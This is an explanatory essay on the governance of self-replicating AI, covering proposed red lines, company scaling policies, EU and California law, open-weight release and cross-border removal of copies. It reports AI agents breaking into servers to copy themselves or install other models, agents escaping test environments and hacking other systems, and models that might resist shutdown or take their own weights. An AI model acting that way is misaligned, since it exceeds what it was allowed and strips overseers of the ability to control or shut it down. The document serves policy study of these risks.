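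One precedent for using a worm against another is Welchia, which was released in 2003. It removed the Blaster worm from infected computers and installed Microsoft's fix, but it also generated so much traffic searching for more computers that it disrupted networks.

An AI version could go wrong in more ways. It would have to break into a stranger's computer to clean it without permission, so its makers would be building something very close to what they wanted to stop. It might delete legitimate software by mistake. Criminals who got hold of it would have a well-tested system for spreading to other computers. Its makers would also need a reliable way to switch off every copy, and nobody has yet shown how to guarantee that.

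Defensive agents are much less risky if they stay on networks whose owners have agreed to use them. They could look for flaws, install fixes and isolate infected machines without copying themselves. This is close to what Guan and colleagues recommend, and it seems clearly worth doing. But it would do little for neglected TV boxes and old routers, because their owners are the least likely to sign up.

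## Rules and commitments on self-replicating AI

The owner of an infected TV box has little reason to clean it, and a developer has less reason to hold back a risky model if its competitors won't do the same. Rules could change both incentives, but those written specifically for self-replication are so far mostly proposals or voluntary commitments. Binding laws mostly deal with it indirectly.

### The proposed ban

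In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings about extreme risks from AI. The signatories of the resulting statement included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of today's AI, as well as Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states that AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. This applies to exact copies and to new AI systems of similar or greater ability.

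The signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and to make access to global markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems wouldn't cross the red lines, through thorough testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. This standard is demanding, because it takes about 300 trials without a successful replication just to show that a model replicates less than 1% of the time, and nobody has a proof for anything like today's language models. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would require developers to make this case to the authorities in their own country.

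Campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025, asking governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines by the end of 2026. The campaign gives examples but doesn't endorse any specific red line. One example would ban developing and deploying systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation. Another, the "termination principle", would ban developing systems that people couldn't immediately shut down after losing meaningful control of them. This comes close to directly banning what premise 5 describes.

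More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Z.ai has signed too, although its open-weight model GLM-5.2 directed the copying in Zhou and Freeman's test. Signing doesn't commit a company to anything specific.

By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement. Agreeing on the wording of a ban is much harder than agreeing that loss of control is a problem. The campaign's organisers report that loss of control came up independently at every workshop they held. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) also lists it among the areas experts raised at a roundtable, but notes that the specific recommendations don't represent full consensus.

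### How anyone would recognise a breach

The Beijing statement prohibits the ability to self-replicate without human approval. The World Economic Forum (2025) instead gives "engaging in unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a red line, which a system would cross only by actually replicating.

If rules ban the ability to self-replicate, a laboratory test can reveal a breach before anyone is harmed. But many existing models would already be in breach. Eleven of the 32 systems in the Fudan tests copied themselves at least once, and nobody can recall the open-weight models among them. A ban on the act of self-replication would not outlaw those models, but the first clear breach might be an outbreak already under way.

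A workable rule would probably need a threshold between the two, such as a maximum success rate against computers with ordinary defences. Regulators would then have to specify the harness, the target machines and the number of attempts, because each can change the success rate a lot.

The Beijing wording also gives odd answers in some realistic cases.

| Case | Would the ban on unapproved copying apply? |
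|---|---|
| An agent with permission to manage a cluster adds replicas of itself | Unclear, because people gave general permission but didn't help with each copy |
| Claude breaks into a server and installs a weaker Qwen model | Probably not, because the new system isn't a copy or of similar ability |
| A criminal orders an agent to spread and helps it to start | Perhaps not, because a human approved and assisted |
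| AI does most of the work of building its successor at a company | Not while people approve and assist |

The most serious gap is the criminal's worm, which the statement's separate ban on autonomous cyberattacks would cover only if the attacks caused serious financial losses or equivalent harm. It would be better to require consent from the owner of the machine that receives the copy. This would prohibit both the worm and Claude's use of Qwen, but still let a company run any number of replicas on its own cluster.

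The campaign cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as evidence that verification is possible. Under the convention, inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. This precedent is encouraging for diplomacy but less so for inspection, because a chemical stockpile is bulky and a model fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could test models that developers gave them and monitor the few sites able to train the largest ones, but they couldn't search every drive for a hidden copy.

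### What Anthropic committed to

Several AI companies have published policies that link dangerous abilities to safeguards. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) made early signs of self-replication a trigger for safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). A model would reach the trigger by passing half of a set of test tasks, and one success in ten tries counted as a pass. Anthropic committed to pause training if the required safeguards weren't ready.

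The company also guessed that the next level, ASL-4, might involve a model that could replicate and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it. A system that could survive determined human resistance for a long time might rank higher. This early policy therefore distinguished between being able to replicate and being impossible to switch off, which many later warnings haven't done.

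Anthropic stopped treating replication as an automatic trigger in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), replication became part of a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that the ability levels it had first considered didn't call for ASL-3.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) uses as its checkpoint the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It mentions replication only as an example of another ability that might deserve attention. The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. Neither these thresholds nor those in the July 2026 version include replication.

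Anthropic removed self-replication from the ASL-3 thresholds 16 months before version 3.0, not in version 3.0 as Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* reports. The removal also came seven months before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, which still failed more than 90% of the time in Palisade's tests. That timing doesn't fit the article's claim that safeguards were reduced almost exactly as abilities rose.

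More importantly, the critics are right that Anthropic could have set a higher threshold if the original was too low, and its published policies don't include one. Self-replication is no longer a remote concern, because Claude Opus 4.6 has since broken into a test server and set up another model there in 81% of attempts.

Anthropic already applies ASL-3 protections because of the risk from chemical and biological weapons, so the missing replication trigger may have made little difference to security so far. However, the May 2025 version of its policy did not require ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that its main concerns at that level didn't depend on insiders stealing weights. A model trying to take its own weights would resemble an insider, so a replication trigger might have led the company to a different conclusion. Its 2026 policy includes a plan to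 log all critical AI development work and look for worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems.

Version 3.0 made a bigger change by ending Anthropic's commitment to meet the required safeguards whatever competitors did. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic doesn't match. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause.

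The argument is reasonable up to a point, but every developer can make it, and if they all do, none of them will stop. That is a good reason for rules that apply to all developers.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

*Preparedness Framework Version 2* (OpenAI, April 2025) split an older category called "model autonomy" into several parts. AI self-improvement became a tracked category, with thresholds that require safeguards. Autonomous replication and adaptation became a research category, which OpenAI studies but which doesn't by itself restrict a release. If the results are worrying, the only response listed is to make replication and adaptation a tracked category.

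OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company judged that its account of how replication could cause such harm wasn't mature enough.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called that "very clearly not true", citing the RepliBench results published the same week. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another critical review, welcomes the research categories. Fortune (2025) reports that some people praised the new version for putting more emphasis on replication. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was generally happy to see an update but objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. His objection applies to replication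 too, because a model that accepts shutdown could stop doing so after fine-tuning.

OpenAI's demotion of the replication category matters less for a model that spreads by hacking. OpenAI defines the category as severe harm that a model could cause without using abilities from the tracked categories, which include cybersecurity. A model that could break into well-defended systems on its own would need safeguards before release, and at the highest level of cybersecurity capability OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate ones. The demotion therefore mainly affects an agent that rents its servers or tricks people into giving it access.

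Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leaders decide whether a model has reached a risk threshold, with advice from an internal group. The company therefore decides whether to call a halt that would lose it money. In a July 2026 article for *Fortune*, Nolan reported that outside experts thought models that had autonomously hacked another company might have reached OpenAI's highest risk level.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, included a warning level for a model that could acquire resources and run copies of itself on rented hardware. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announces the third version, doesn't mention replication, but it describes protections against misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. When a model reaches the level at which it could greatly speed up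 AI research, the company reviews the case that it is safe before releasing it. The new version extends this review to large-scale use inside the company.

All three companies have moved away from treating replication as a danger with its own threshold. One argument for this is that copying isn't harmful in itself and the broader categories cover some of the worst outcomes. But it also makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether a company tests for replication or what result would make it stop.

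### AI laws in the EU and California

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these company policies provided a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and its introductory text lists models copying themselves as an example. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which requires them to consider the risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists self-replication as one possible cause of this loss of control. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

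SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. It defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law recognises a model evading the control of its developer or user as one way this could happen, but replication doesn't qualify without harm on that scale. A worm on a million TV boxes would have to do an average of more than $1,000 of damage to each to pass the financial threshold.

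OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its plan for meeting both laws. It has three tiers for loss of control, and the top tier includes, for example, a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for risks from self-improvement, and doesn't list self-replication as a cause of loss of control. The laws can make a company write and follow a plan, but the company still has a lot of freedom over what the plan contains.

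Both laws also focus on very large training runs. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and SB 53 starts at 10²⁶. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text. Alibaba reported using 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models. For a model with 27 billion weights, that gives:

6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations

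This is below both thresholds, yet a Qwen model of this size copied itself to a vulnerable server in a third of Palisade's attempts. The Commission can add a smaller model to its list, but someone would first have to recognise that the model is dangerous.

It is also unclear whether the EU's rules cover accidents during testing. On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both companies disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, a replication test that went wrong before a model's release might be exempt too.

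### Older laws that also apply

Breaking into a computer is already a crime in most countries, whether or not the intruder uses AI. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm that disrupted thousands of computers. A jury convicted him, and in 1991 an appeals court ruled that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to access the computers without permission, not that he meant to cause damage. Someone who deliberately released an AI worm could hardly defend themselves by arguing that they expected it to be harmless.

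Criminal law is much less useful if nobody intended the break-in. Courts cannot jail a model, and prosecutors might struggle to show that a developer meant its agent to enter a stranger's computer. The victims could still sue the developer for negligence, but they would have to trace the worm back to that developer.

Laws on connected devices apply regardless of anyone's intentions. Since April 2024, Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on household devices and required manufacturers to state how long they will provide security updates, although it doesn't set a minimum period. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will go further from December 2027, requiring secure default settings and, for most products, at least five years of security updates.

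These rules may do more against self-replication than many rules that mention AI, because they also hinder ordinary malware. But authorities may struggle to enforce them against an unknown brand that sells cheap boxes through online marketplaces.

### Whether to restrict open-weight models

Most of these rules assume that a company stays in control of its model. The Commission could still order a company to withdraw a model after publishing the weights, but the order wouldn't affect copies people had already downloaded. Releasing an open-weight model arguably breaks the termination principle, because nobody can then shut down every copy.

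Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly, and that developers could provide many of the same benefits in other ways, for example by giving researchers controlled access. Self-replication strengthens their case, because if an openly released model turns out to be good at spreading, its developer can't correct it.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that people should judge the release of an open-weight model by how much risk it adds to what is already available. Anyone can download Qwen3.6-27B or GLM-5.2 today, so withholding another model of the same ability would achieve little. Open weights also help defenders. A hospital can use such a model to look for flaws in its own network without sending sensitive data to an outside company, and the Toronto researchers needed one to study full replication.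 Restrictions would also give more power to the few companies with the best proprietary models. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended monitoring open-weight models rather than restricting them.

Kapoor and colleagues' test is a good one, but its result differs for the first model to reach a new level. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model in Zhou and Freeman's test to complete the whole process, so its release probably added more risk than releasing a second model like it would. If developers compare each new model only with the one before, many small increases in risk could also add up to a large one.

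Restrictions are also difficult in practice because they need nearly every developer to cooperate. Suppose ten developers each have a model that can replicate well, and each independently has a 90% chance of withholding it. The chance that all ten do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. One country's ban would do little if developers elsewhere kept publishing such models.

Delaying a model's release can be worthwhile even if somebody eventually publishes a similar one, because it gives defenders time to prepare. The evidence supports testing the most capable open-weight models before release and holding back any that can spread through reasonably well-defended networks. Most open-weight models pose little risk of this kind, so the evidence doesn't support restricting them in general.

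### Acting across borders

Governments would also need rules for removing copies after an outbreak. Police can usually act only on computers in their own country. In January 2025, for example, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had remotely deleted malware called PlugX from about 4,258 computers. French investigators had helped develop the method, but the warrants from American courts covered only computers in the United States.

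Suppose a population of a million AI copies doubles every three days, and 50,000 of them are in countries that do nothing to remove them. Even if every other country removed its copies at once, the remaining 50,000 could grow back to a million in about 13 days if they found enough machines. A few uncooperative countries could therefore undo much of the others' work, unless the others fixed the flaws that had let the copies in.

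The international initiatives of late 2026 don't yet deal specifically with self-replication. In September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reports that six of them have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards could cover how companies contain their agents.

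On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The proposal sets out broad aims but no plan for an outbreak of self-replicating AI. It would help if countries also agreed in advance who may order the removal of copies, how quickly each country must act, and what evidence it must share with the others.
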